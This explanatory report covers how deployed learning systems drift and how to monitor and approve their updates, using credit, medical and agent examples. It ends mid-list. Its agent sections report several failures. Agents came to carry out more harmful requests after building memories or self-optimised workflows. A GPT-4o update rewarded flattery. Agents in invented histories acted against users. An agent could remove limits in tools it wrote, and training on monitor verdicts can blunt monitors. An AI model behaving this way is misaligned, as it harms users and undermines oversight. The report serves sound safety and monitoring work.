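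The agents in the table used a fixed memory that the researchers had prepared in advance. Other agents kept adding to their memories as they worked. Their rates of harmful compliance mostly rose early and then stayed high, and none returned to its starting level. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, one model's rate rose from about 52% to over 55%.

The agents seem to become less safe because of what the memories contain, not because the memories make the prompt longer. Long prompts can worsen a model's performance, so Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by replacing the memories with additional instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, compared with 37% originally and 51% with memories it had gathered as it worked. A memory of a successful task describes how to carry it out and usually contains nothing about when to refuse.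 Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

Part of the increase has a less worrying cause. The researchers examined household cases in which Claude had changed from a safe response to an unsafe one, and attributed 39% of them to better formatting. The memories had shown the agent how to lay out its plan correctly, so it could complete tasks it had previously failed for technical reasons. In those cases, the agent had become more competent but not necessarily more willing to do harm.

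When the researchers updated the agent's memory with harmful tasks it had refused, its compliance with harmful tasks rose much less. But the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse.

Shao and colleagues found an even larger change in a coding agent that summarised lessons from its earlier work. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the rate to 66.9%, which suggests that it had relied too heavily on its memories.

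Two independent teams have therefore found the same direction of change with different agents. Their results give a company a good reason to repeat its safety tests after an agent has built up a memory. The percentages are not estimates of how often deployed products cause harm, because the tests used research software and simulated tasks. A commercial product could filter what enters its memory or block a harmful action after the model has chosen it.

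### Decisions change the next round of data

When a decision affects the outcome a system is trying to predict, the system learns from data it has helped to create. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it considers them risky. The higher payments then make the borrower more likely to default.

Suppose 10% of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of estimated risk raises the actual default rate by b points. If the bank retrains its model on each new group of loans, then

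next estimate = 10 + b × last estimate.

If b is 0.5 and the first estimate is 0, the next estimates are 10%, 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%, and they settle at 20%. If b is 1.2, they are 10%, 22%, 36.4% and 53.7%, and they keep growing. The seventh would be over 100%, so the bank would have to stop lending or change its rule before then. The same retraining procedure is stable in one market and unstable in another, and the bank may not know which market it is in.

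In general, each round multiplies the distance from the settling point by b. At b = 0.5, the distance falls from 20 to 10, then to 5 and 2.5. If b is negative, the estimates alternate above and below the settling point. This could happen when police send more patrols to places where a model predicts crime and the patrols deter it. With b = −0.5, the estimates would be 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, eventually settling at about 6.7.

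Perdomo and colleagues prove a condition under which this kind of loop settles for models with many weights. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β.

The three terms describe the environment and the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

- **ε, the sensitivity**, measures how strongly the model affects the data. If two versions of the model differ by a distance of 1, the data they lead to differ by at most ε. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the points in one set to turn it into the other.
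- **β, the joint smoothness**, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. If the weights or the data change by 1, the slope changes by at most β.
- **γ, the strong convexity**, is the minimum curvature of the loss. A loss with a large γ looks like a steep bowl, so a small change in the data moves its lowest point only slightly.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between two versions by at most εβ ÷ γ, which corresponds to b. An example in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) makes the connection exact. If the data always equal 1 + ε × the last estimate, and training minimises the example's loss completely, then

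next estimate = (β ÷ γ) × (1 + ε × last estimate).

When β ÷ γ = 10, the limit on the sensitivity ε is 0.1. If ε is 0.05, which is within the limit, each new estimate is 10 + 0.5 × the last estimate. If ε is 0.12, which is above the limit, each new estimate is 10 + 1.2 × the last estimate.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen if a navigation app predicts a traffic jam and every driver avoids the road. The road is then clear, so the retrained app predicts no jam and the drivers come back. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a system can quickly become unstable when a small change in the model makes the data jump.

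The estimate can settle at a bad result. When b is 0.5, the bank's final estimate of 20% is correct, because 20% of its borrowers default at the interest rate it charges. At the lowest rate, only 10% would default. The model would pass an accuracy test even though the bank's predictions had doubled the number of defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender using real credit records from 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but not when they reacted strongly. Adjusting the weights by one small step per round also settled under weak reactions, although none of the settings met the stricter mathematical condition for that method, so a system that fails the condition can still be stable. The applicants'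 reactions followed a formula, so the simulation does not show how strongly real borrowers respond.

### The feedback rewards something else

A system can learn accurately from its feedback and still get worse, because the feedback only approximates what its maker wants. In the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, for example, users' ratings had helped to reward flattery. A maker often discovers how the feedback differs from its goals only after the system has learned to exploit the difference.

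Shao and colleagues tested this with 40 invented case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history described an agent's earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request where repeating the successful action could harm someone. In one medical case, the agent had done well by reassuring people. When a user then reported being shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

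On average, the seven models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases with the histories and in none without them. When told to treat the histories only as references, they still did so in 51.4% of cases. The researchers wrote the histories to create this conflict, so the percentages do not measure how often real feedback is this misleading.

An automatic search for better performance can also lead to harmful results without producing anything that looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues used software to redesign a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, with scores on programming problems as feedback. The final workflow generated three answers and chose the best. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to choose more detailed answers, and a detailed answer to a harmful request is often more harmful than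 a vague one.

The judge that provides the feedback can also change, because some systems use a model to score their own proposed updates and then train that model further. Gong and colleagues warn that the model's blind spots may grow if its new training data consist of outputs it has already approved. Similarly, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) explains that training a system on its monitor's verdicts can make the monitor less informative.

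### When learning is predictable

Some learning systems are much easier to predict than these examples suggest, partly because each change is smaller. With the learning rate of 0.05, the bank's weight on late payments never settles completely, even if the default rate stays at 8%. In the long run, the woman's score would be between about 9% and 16% roughly two-thirds of the time. If the bank cut the learning rate to 0.005, that range would narrow to 11% to 13%, but the model would need ten times as many loans to adjust to a real change in the economy.

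A stable environment also makes changes easier to predict. If borrowers stay the same and lending decisions do not affect who defaults, a bank that retrains on 1,000 loans can estimate an 8% default rate with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points. With 100,000 loans, the typical error falls to 0.09 points. In these conditions, retraining on more data makes the model more predictable. A factory system that inspects the same product under the same lighting may come close to these conditions, but a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes does not.

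Formal guarantees cover some systems that influence their own data. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that repeated retraining can converge if the data respond to the model in a suitably regular way, even when the loss is not bowl-shaped, as is usually the case for neural networks. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the original theorem gives no guarantee if any of its three assumptions fails.

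To use the theorem, the bank needs a value for ε, which measures how strongly its decisions affect borrowers, and it usually doesn't know this. It could estimate ε by offering slightly different interest rates to random groups and comparing their default rates. The theorem also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. A recession breaks that assumption, because borrowers who could repay in March may be unable to in September, whatever the model does. The guarantee therefore covers changes in the data that result from the bank's decisions, but not changes from other causes.

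### Hard to predict, possible to bound

An organisation that cannot predict exactly what a system will learn may still be able to limit how far the system can change or how much harm it can cause. The bank does not know whether the weight on late payments will rise or fall by June, but its software can stop the weight from moving by more than 0.1 without someone's approval. If the other weights stay fixed, the woman's score will remain between just over 10% and 14.3%, so the bank knows in advance that this change alone cannot turn her refusal into a loan.

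Such limits become less useful as more weights can move. If every weight can change by up to 0.1 and her feature values add up to 10, her score could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. In a language model with billions of weights, a limit on each weight is almost no help in predicting the answers.

The overall direction of a change is sometimes easier to predict than individual cases. Given the results from Zhao and colleagues, it is reasonable to expect that a similar agent will carry out more harmful requests once it has built up memories of completed tasks, but nobody could say which requests it would newly accept. The general expectation is enough for a company deciding whether to test the agent again.

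Testing an update before it takes effect can also limit the harm, but tests predict its effects imperfectly. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the test results used to accept or reject updates agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time.

Limits on actions are more dependable because they do not require anyone to predict what the agent will learn. If a bank's payment system accepts at most 20 payments a day from an agent, of up to $500 each, the agent cannot send more than $10,000 in a day. The bank still cannot predict which payments will be wrong, and some harms, such as a damaging e-mail, have no obvious maximum. The limit also has to be in software that the agent cannot change. If the limit is in a tool that the agent wrote for itself, the agent could remove it the next time it revises the tool.

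## Detecting that a system has changed

Nobody can predict in March what the bank's credit model will learn by September, but the bank can measure then how much the model has changed. To do so, it needs a record of the model's earlier behaviour and a rule for telling a real change from ordinary variation. This is difficult because the most informative measurement, the error rate, is usually the last to become available.

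### What to compare

| What the bank compares | What a change may reveal | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as applicants' incomes | Different people are applying, or a data feed is broken | Same day | A change in how income relates to repayment |
| Outputs, such as scores and refusals | Different applicants, or a different model | Same day | Whether the new decisions are better or worse |
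| Human overrides | Reviewers disagree with the system more often | Days to weeks | Errors that reviewers accept |
| Answers to fixed test cases | The system itself has changed | Whenever the bank runs the test | Changes in the world |
| Error rate | Decisions have become worse | Months or years for loans | Errors on refused applicants |

The comparisons are more useful together. If refusals rise from 30% to 40% while the model's answers to the test cases stay the same, the applicants have probably changed. If the test answers change too, the model itself has probably changed.

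Banks often summarise a change in inputs or scores with the population stability index. They sort the cases into bands, compare each band's share with its earlier share, and add up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

If 25% of applicants used to have low scores, 50% medium and 25% high, and the shares are now 10%, 45% and 45%, the index is 0.26. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that financial firms commonly treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, although this rule of thumb has no known error rate. A high index does not prove harm, because the bank may have advertised to a new group of people whom the model scores well.

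Override rates also need careful interpretation, because they can rise when a new reviewer is stricter and fall when reviewers stop checking. But people still notice things that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

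### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose the credit model starts to underestimate risk on 1 March, and the bank counts a loan as a default once a payment is 90 days late. The first payments fall due on 1 April, so the first defaults appear at the end of June. The bank won't know what share of the March loans default within a year until the following March, and by then it will have used faulty scores to make loans for 12 months.

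Recent loans also look safer than they are, because they have had less time to default. The bank can correct for this by comparing loans at the same age, for example by counting how many borrowers missed a payment within the first three months. Missed payments are an imperfect substitute for defaults, but the bank sees them much sooner.

Checks on inputs can detect some changes before outcomes are known. Solozobov tested them on about 590,000 card transactions, hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days and introducing artificial changes. A combination of input and score checks found every change that affected the inputs, but none that altered only the inputs' relation to fraud. No check on inputs alone could have found the latter, and fraudsters have a reason to cause such changes because they try to make their payments look normal. The study is one researcher's simulation, so the perfect detection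 rate for input changes may not carry over to real ones.

Another substitute is to estimate the error rate from the model's own probabilities. If a model gives each of 100 borrowers a 5% chance of default, the expected number of defaults is five. This method works only while the probabilities are accurate, and Solozobov points out that it tends to overestimate performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

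If a medical model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and the doctor's treatment prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts a monitoring method to handle this problem and to account for changes in how doctors use the model over time.

When an outcome can take years to appear, a measure that is available sooner can help. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that ran Google's AI silently at 12 sites in London, so that it had no effect on patients. Some cancers come to light only at the next screening, three years later, so the researchers tracked the recall rate, the share of women the AI would have called back for more tests. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3%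 at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers raised the AI's threshold, and its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The AI still ranked women by risk as well as before, but its threshold came from 2016 data and no longer suited scans from 2023. In the researchers' older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the older model. The problem showed up quickly in the recall rate, but that rate could not be used to tell how many cancers the AI missed.

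### Running the same test cases again

With a fixed set of test cases, the bank doesn't have to wait for outcomes, because it already knows the right answers. The inputs also stay constant, so if an unchanged credit model always gives the same score for the same input, a single different score proves that something in the system has changed.

Comparing the answers case by case reveals more than comparing two totals. Suppose that, out of 500 cases, 12 answers went from right to wrong between March and September and seven went from wrong to right. The error rate rose by only one percentage point, but 19 decisions changed. These changes don't clearly show that the model got worse, because if each were equally likely to go either way, 12 or more of the 19 would be for the worse about 18% of the time.

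Because an agent's answers vary from run to run, the bank has to run each case several times. The agent also must not learn from the test. Lin and colleagues saved each of their trading agents at six points, before any learning and after each session, and tested read-only copies on cases the agents had never learned from. They also repeated tests with the stored skills switched off. This lowered the score by 1.24 for agents using SkillBoost and made almost no difference for those using SkillOpt, so only SkillBoost's skills clearly helped on those tests.

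Test cases become outdated, and a system repeatedly tested on them may learn the answers. The bank can keep some cases secret and add new ones each year, but it should also keep the old ones so it can still compare the system with earlier versions.

### The cumulative sum chart

A small rise in errors is easy to overlook in daily figures. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 incomes a day, and payroll records show the next day which results were wrong. The error rate is normally 2%, but the daily figure varies by chance and falls between 1.2% and 2.8% on about 95 days in 100. If the true rate rises to 3%, about four in ten daily figures will still fall within that range.

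The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses from day to day:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k).

Here x(t) is the error rate on day t, and the baseline is the normal rate. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps ordinary variation from building up. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) explains that k is typically half the smallest rise the user wants to detect quickly. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, the bank therefore sets k at 0.5 percentage points. It sets h at 2.2 points.

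In this invented run, the true error rate rises to 3% on day 4:

| Day | Error rate | Error rate − 2.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.1% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3.6% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 2.4% | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.3% | 0.8 | 2.6, alarm |

No single day looks conclusive, but the alarm comes on the fifth day of the higher rate. That is also the average delay. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) gives a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

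average delay = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²).

Δ is the average daily growth of S divided by the standard deviation of the daily error rate, and b is h divided by the same standard deviation, plus 1.166. At an error rate of 3%, the standard deviation is 0.54 points and S grows by 0.5 points a day. That makes Δ about 0.93 and b about 5.2, so the average delay is about five days.

A lower h gives faster alarms but more false ones. The time between false alarms in the table is calculated from the probabilities of different daily error counts when the true error rate stays at 2%.

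| h | Average delay after a rise to 3% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 points | 5 days | About 300 years |
| 1.1 points | 3 days | A little over 2 years |
| 0.5 points | 2 days | About 2 months |

For this agent, 1.1 looks like a better choice than 2.2, since it saves two days in exchange for one false alarm every couple of years. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often come in clusters, for example when a scanner is dirty for a morning. False alarms would therefore be more frequent than in the table. With 100 decisions a day instead of 1,000, even an h of 2.2 would produce a false alarm about every two weeks.

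### Adaptive windows

Unlike the cumulative sum chart, an adaptive-window test doesn't need a baseline or a size of change to look for. ADWIN, a widely used example, keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older part, so the window grows while the system is stable and shrinks after a change.

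*What Changed?* (2026) compares several detectors on artificial data. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one set of data streams, and tuning it to avoid false alarms did not improve this figure. Detectors based on error rates raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, which wrongly indicated that the model needed retraining. The paper also introduces its own detector, which made no mistakes on the same data, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

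Figures for detection speed can also mislead. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that its measure of delay counts only the changes a detector finds. A detector that catches a few obvious changes immediately and misses the rest will look very fast.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

If a bank runs an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate every day on fresh data, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. More generally, Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that such a test will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, even when the model is stable.

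Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One version keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. To test whether the error rate has risen from 2% to 3%, it multiplies the score by 1.5 (3% ÷ 2%) after each error and by about 0.99 (97% ÷ 98%) after each correct decision. A day with 30 errors in 1,000 decisions multiplies the score by about nine, and a day with 20 errors divides it by about seven. If the true rate is still 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the bank checks it.

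This guarantee makes the test slower to detect a change after a quiet period. After ten ordinary days, the score is so low that it takes about ten bad days to reach 20. The cumulative sum chart reacts faster in this situation because S cannot fall below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm. Developers can also start a new test at regular intervals, which restores some of the speed but weakens the guarantee.

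*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies such tests to models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people do, which makes a model look wrong even if it still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu therefore tests the number of early repayments separately from which borrowers repay early, using data on 1.3 million loans from the mortgage company Freddie Mac.

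For a model frozen in 2015, monitoring began in January 2016. The test of overall numbers raised an alarm in January 2018, and a test for a change in the link between scores and repayment raised one in April 2018. In simulations where that link never changed, the second test raised an alarm in fewer than 2% of runs, each covering almost ten years. Xu also studied the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases. Here it is the chance that the model scores a random borrower who repays early above a random one who does not. In the development data for a model retrained every year, about 78% of the monthly variation in AUC could occur with no change in the link between scores and repayment, so a team that reacted to every monthly dip would mostly be responding to chance and changes in the mix of loans.

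### A baseline that follows the decline

Quality-control engineers usually compare new results with a fixed baseline. Franck and colleagues point out that software for detecting drift more often uses the average of all results so far, including the newest. If the system gets worse slowly, the baseline gets worse with it.

Suppose the agent's error rate rises by 0.02 points a day, from 2% to 4% over 100 days. Leaving out random variation, and with k and h at 0.5 and 2.2 points, the results would be:

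| Baseline | When the alarm comes | Error rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2% | Day 40 | 2.8% |
| Average of all days so far | Day 71 | 3.4% |
| Average of the previous 30 days | Never | 4% on day 100 |

The 30-day average stays only 0.31 points behind the current error rate, less than the allowance of 0.5, so S never starts to grow. Gradual change can also go undetected when a developer compares each new version of a self-learning system only with the version before it. Ten updates could each add 0.2 points to the error rate and pass every comparison, yet together double it from 2% to 4%. A comparison with the original version would show the total increase. Some changes to the baseline are legitimate, for example after a bank enters a new market, but a person should decide on them and record the reason.

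### What averages hide

A chart of the overall error rate can miss serious harm to a small group. If 20 of the 1,000 people whose incomes the agent checks each day are self-employed, and the error rate for them rises from 2% to 20%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.36%. That rise is less than the allowance k, so the chart would probably not raise an alarm for a long time. A separate chart for self-employed people would show about four errors a day instead of one every two or three days.

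Separate charts bring more false alarms. If the bank ran 200 of them, each with a false alarm every 850 days, it would get a false alarm about every four days. Small groups also provide little data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring the AI's detection rate to within five percentage points would require 150 to 200 cancers found by screening in each group of women, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their silent trial had 9,266 examinations and 73 cancers in total, so it was too small to show whether the AI worked equally well for every group.

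Rare but severe failures also disappear in an average. If one income check in 100,000 exposes an applicant's documents to a stranger, the agent will do this about four times a year. If the risk doubled, the expected number would rise to about seven. That increase could easily be chance, and it would have no visible effect on the error rate. Each such case needs its own investigation, whatever the chart shows.

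### A risk score used for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model that estimates each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Scores in the top tenth are classed as high risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the model's original formula to 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2020 and compared the scores with what happened to the patients.

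| | Scores from December 2016 | Scores from December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who went into hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Precision | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| False alarm rate | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Detection rate | 48% | 48% |
| Correct classifications | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Overall accuracy did not change, but false alarms rose by about 18,000. Most of the drift came with the COVID-19 pandemic, and there was little before 2019.

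The outcome becoming rarer can explain nearly all of the fall in precision. The model always selects about a tenth of patients, so if it finds 48% of those who go into hospital or die, a fall in the share of patients who do from 3.8% to 3.0% would reduce precision to about 14.4%. Some of the extra false alarms may also have been people who would have gone into hospital in a normal year but stayed away during the pandemic.

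The drift also undermined a measure of care quality. The agency tracks the share of high-risk patients who receive a palliative care visit, which fell only from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. A manager who looked only at this measure would have seen nothing unusual, but over the same period false alarms rose from 61% to 69% of the high-risk patients who had such a visit.

Kolla and colleagues used past records, with one score per patient per year, so their study does not show how quickly live monitoring would have detected the change. It also covers a single health system, and results for other models have varied. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis continued to rank patients about equally well over several years at two hospitals. But *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for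 Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* found that performance declined slowly in every model it tested on British data.

Whether a system appears to have changed can depend on the measure used. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 on records from the next six years. Its AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 in training to 0.875, but its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The larger error might not have mattered to a hospital that used the model to decide whom to see first, but it would have been a serious problem for one that used it to plan beds.

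### Retesting the monitor

An automated monitor that judges single log entries may work less well after an update to the AI system, even if the monitor is unchanged. Its detection rate was measured on the earlier version's mistakes, and the new version may make different ones. A probe is especially vulnerable because it reads the model's internal activity, and new weights can change the pattern the probe learned to recognise.

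The number of flags may not reveal that a system has changed. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful entries in a log of 10,000. An update then doubles the number of harmful entries to 200 and halves the monitor's detection rate to 40%. The monitor still catches 80, so if its false alarm rate stays the same, reviewers see almost the same number of flags as before, even though the number of missed harmful entries has risen from 20 to 120.

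To measure the monitor's detection rate on the new version, testers need harmful entries which that version has produced, for example in tasks designed to provoke mistakes. They also need people to label a random sample of its ordinary entries, including unflagged ones. Replaying old transcripts is not enough, because the old version produced them and an unchanged monitor should give roughly the same results on them as before. As with planted test cases, a small test gives only a rough estimate and could miss a moderate decline in the detection rate.

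Old transcripts are useful for checking whether the monitor itself has changed. This can happen when a supplier updates the language model the monitor runs on. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies systems in which one language model judges another's work, and uses a fixed set of cases to find out which has changed. If the judge starts to score these cases differently, it has changed.

The researchers compared ways of analysing the scores on two datasets. A simple test on a moving window, which they describe as the industry default, raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs where nothing had changed. An anytime-valid test raised them in about 3% of such runs on both datasets. It detected 97% of the changes in the judge on one dataset and 83% to 100% on the other, depending on the change. A judge can pass this check and still be a poor monitor of a new version of the system it monitors, because the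 fixed cases contain none of that version's mistakes.

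## Approving, staging and reversing updates

A drift alarm comes only after a change has started to affect people. An organisation can prevent some of the harm by holding back each update until it passes a series of checks, and by staying able to restore the previous version.

### One update from proposal to rollback

In June, the bank retrains its credit model on loans whose outcomes it now knows. Version 4.2 is live, and version 4.3 is the proposed replacement.

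| Stage | What happens | What stops the update | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Engineers state what they changed, why, and what effect they expect | No clear reason, or no saved copy of 4.2 | The manager responsible for the model |
| Tests against a fixed reference | 4.3, 4.2 and the original version score the same past loans | More errors than the limit allows, overall or for any group | A tester from outside the team that built 4.3 |
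| Silent trial | 4.3 scores live applications, but 4.2 still makes the decisions | Differences from 4.2 that nobody can explain | The tester and an experienced lender |
| Small release | 4.3 decides a random 5% of applications | Refusals, overrides or complaints above a set limit | Software pauses the release, and the manager decides whether to resume |
| Full release | 4.3 decides every application | A drift alarm or a serious incident | The manager approves, and the employee on duty can reverse it |
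| Rollback | 4.2 takes over again | Only a missing or unusable copy of 4.2 | The employee on duty acts, and the manager must approve any return to 4.3 |

The bank should set the limits before it sees any results, because people who have spent months on an update may be tempted to explain away a bad result. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *AI Application Operations*, based on workshops with companies and public agencies. In their framework, a project has to meet a threshold set in advance at each step from proof of concept to basic product to full rollout. They treat these thresholds as provisional, since evidence from real use counts for more than anything a team learns earlier.

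A later stage can reveal faults that an earlier one misses. For example, a silent trial can reveal that the bank's new application form sends incomes in a different format, which a test on past loans cannot. The silent trial in London breast screening showed, before any women were affected, that Google's AI would recall too many of them. Nobody receives the new version's decisions during a silent trial, so the bank needs a small release to find out how people react to them.

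If the bank handles 1,000 applications a day, a release to 5% of them produces 500 decisions in ten days. A rise in refusals from 30% to 40% would be obvious, because the bank would see about 200 refusals instead of 150. But a fault that affects one application in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing at all. The release also ends months before the first defaults, so the bank must rely on early signs such as complaints, or accept that it does not yet know how the new version affects repayment.

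People tend to have less of a role in this sequence as organisations automate it. Jönsson and colleagues use a Microsoft scale that runs from level 0 to level 4. At level 2, training is automatic but people still release each version. At level 3, software also releases new versions, and at level 4 it retrains them continuously as well. By then, nobody approves individual updates, and the manager mainly decides where to set the thresholds.

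### When a system writes its own memories or tools

The income-checking agent can change its own behaviour whenever it saves a note, without an engineer proposing a new version. In the process Chen and colleagues describe, a selected update still has to go through a final step that commits, revises, ignores or quarantines it.

The bank can use quarantine to create a release point where there was none. For example, the agent's note to take a fifth off one employer's pre-tax figures, which it wrote after a reviewer's correction, could go through these steps:

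1. The agent saves the note in quarantine, where it cannot act on it.
2. Software attaches the reviewer's correction and limits the note to that employer.
3. A copy of the agent processes a fixed set of letters with and without the note, including letters from other employers.
4. If the note improves the results for that employer and changes no others, software approves it. If the agent has written a program or a rule for all employers, a reviewer must approve it.
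5. The note joins the live memory that night, with an expiry date.

Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an item from "activation authority", which is permission for the stored item to influence a later decision. An agent could therefore keep an unapproved note for a reviewer to read without being allowed to follow it as an instruction. They also warn that an update that passes its checks has met only the requirements someone built into those checks.

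Quarantine may let the agent repeat its mistake until the evening. Notes that are harmless alone can also cause harm together, so the bank needs to test the whole memory as well as each addition. Even then, a pass may be weak evidence, as Lin and colleagues found when they compared such tests with results on unseen tasks.

### How a series of approvals can go wrong

Small declines can add up even if every version passes a comparison with the previous one. If the bank lets each new version be one percentage point less accurate than the last, perhaps because the new one is cheaper, ten approvals can reduce accuracy from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule.

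*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this gradual decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials that test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, quality can fall step by step. Feng and colleagues consider the risk greater for software because makers can update it quickly and easily. Even without bad intentions, a maker might remove some inputs to make a model cheaper, or repeatedly fit the model too closely to its training data.

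Repeated testing adds to the problem, as it does with daily drift tests. If the bank tests 20 useless updates, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

At the pace Cursor reported in March 2026, with a new version about every five hours, a developer would reach 20 updates in about four days.

An error budget limits the chance of wrongly approving any update in a series. To keep that chance below 5% across 20 updates, the bank can test each one at the 0.25% level. It would need about 2.2 times as many test cases as at the 5% level to have the same 80% chance of recognising a real improvement. If the bank does not know how many updates to expect, it could use half of the remaining budget on each. But the tenth update would then be tested at the 0.005% level, and hardly any real improvement would pass.

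Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by restoring the budget over time. One of their policies limits the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. The part of the budget a test uses becomes available again once the test is no longer in the window. The policy also compares each new version with every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and rejects it at the first comparison it fails.

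They tested this policy and several simpler ones in simulations. A version passed a comparison if it was better on at least one of two accuracy measures and at most five points worse on the other. The table shows the final detection rate, averaged over 50 runs.

| Approval policy | New versions get steadily worse | New versions improve, then alternately decline and improve |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
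| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, using an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |

When new versions got steadily worse, comparing each one only with the last approved version led to a loss of about seven points. Comparing only with the original prevented most of that loss, but it worked less well when quality rose and fell, because the original was weak and a version could be much worse than the best one so far and still pass. A fixed reference should therefore include the best earlier versions as well as the original.

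These results assume that patients and data stay the same. In another simulation, where different versions did better at different times, the policy with the error budget approved some versions that looked better only for a while. Its average detection rate was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules for data that shift over time.

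Fresh test data is another safeguard. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 1,000 cases, and all of them have a true accuracy of 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the top-scoring version will appear, on average, about 1.8 percentage points more accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues therefore test each version only on data collected after its developer has proposed it. The bank can keep the same reference version by running it on the new cases too. For loans, though, new cases with known outcomes take months or years to collect.

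### A safety test inside the learning algorithm

The approval tests described so far examine an update after someone has trained it. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, make the test part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, for which any value above 0 is unacceptable. The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable version. The algorithm must then ensure that

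P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the bank accepts wrong incomes in up to 5% of checks, g is the error rate minus 5%. Suppose δ is also 5%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the idea to training from human feedback, gives the order of the steps:

1. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
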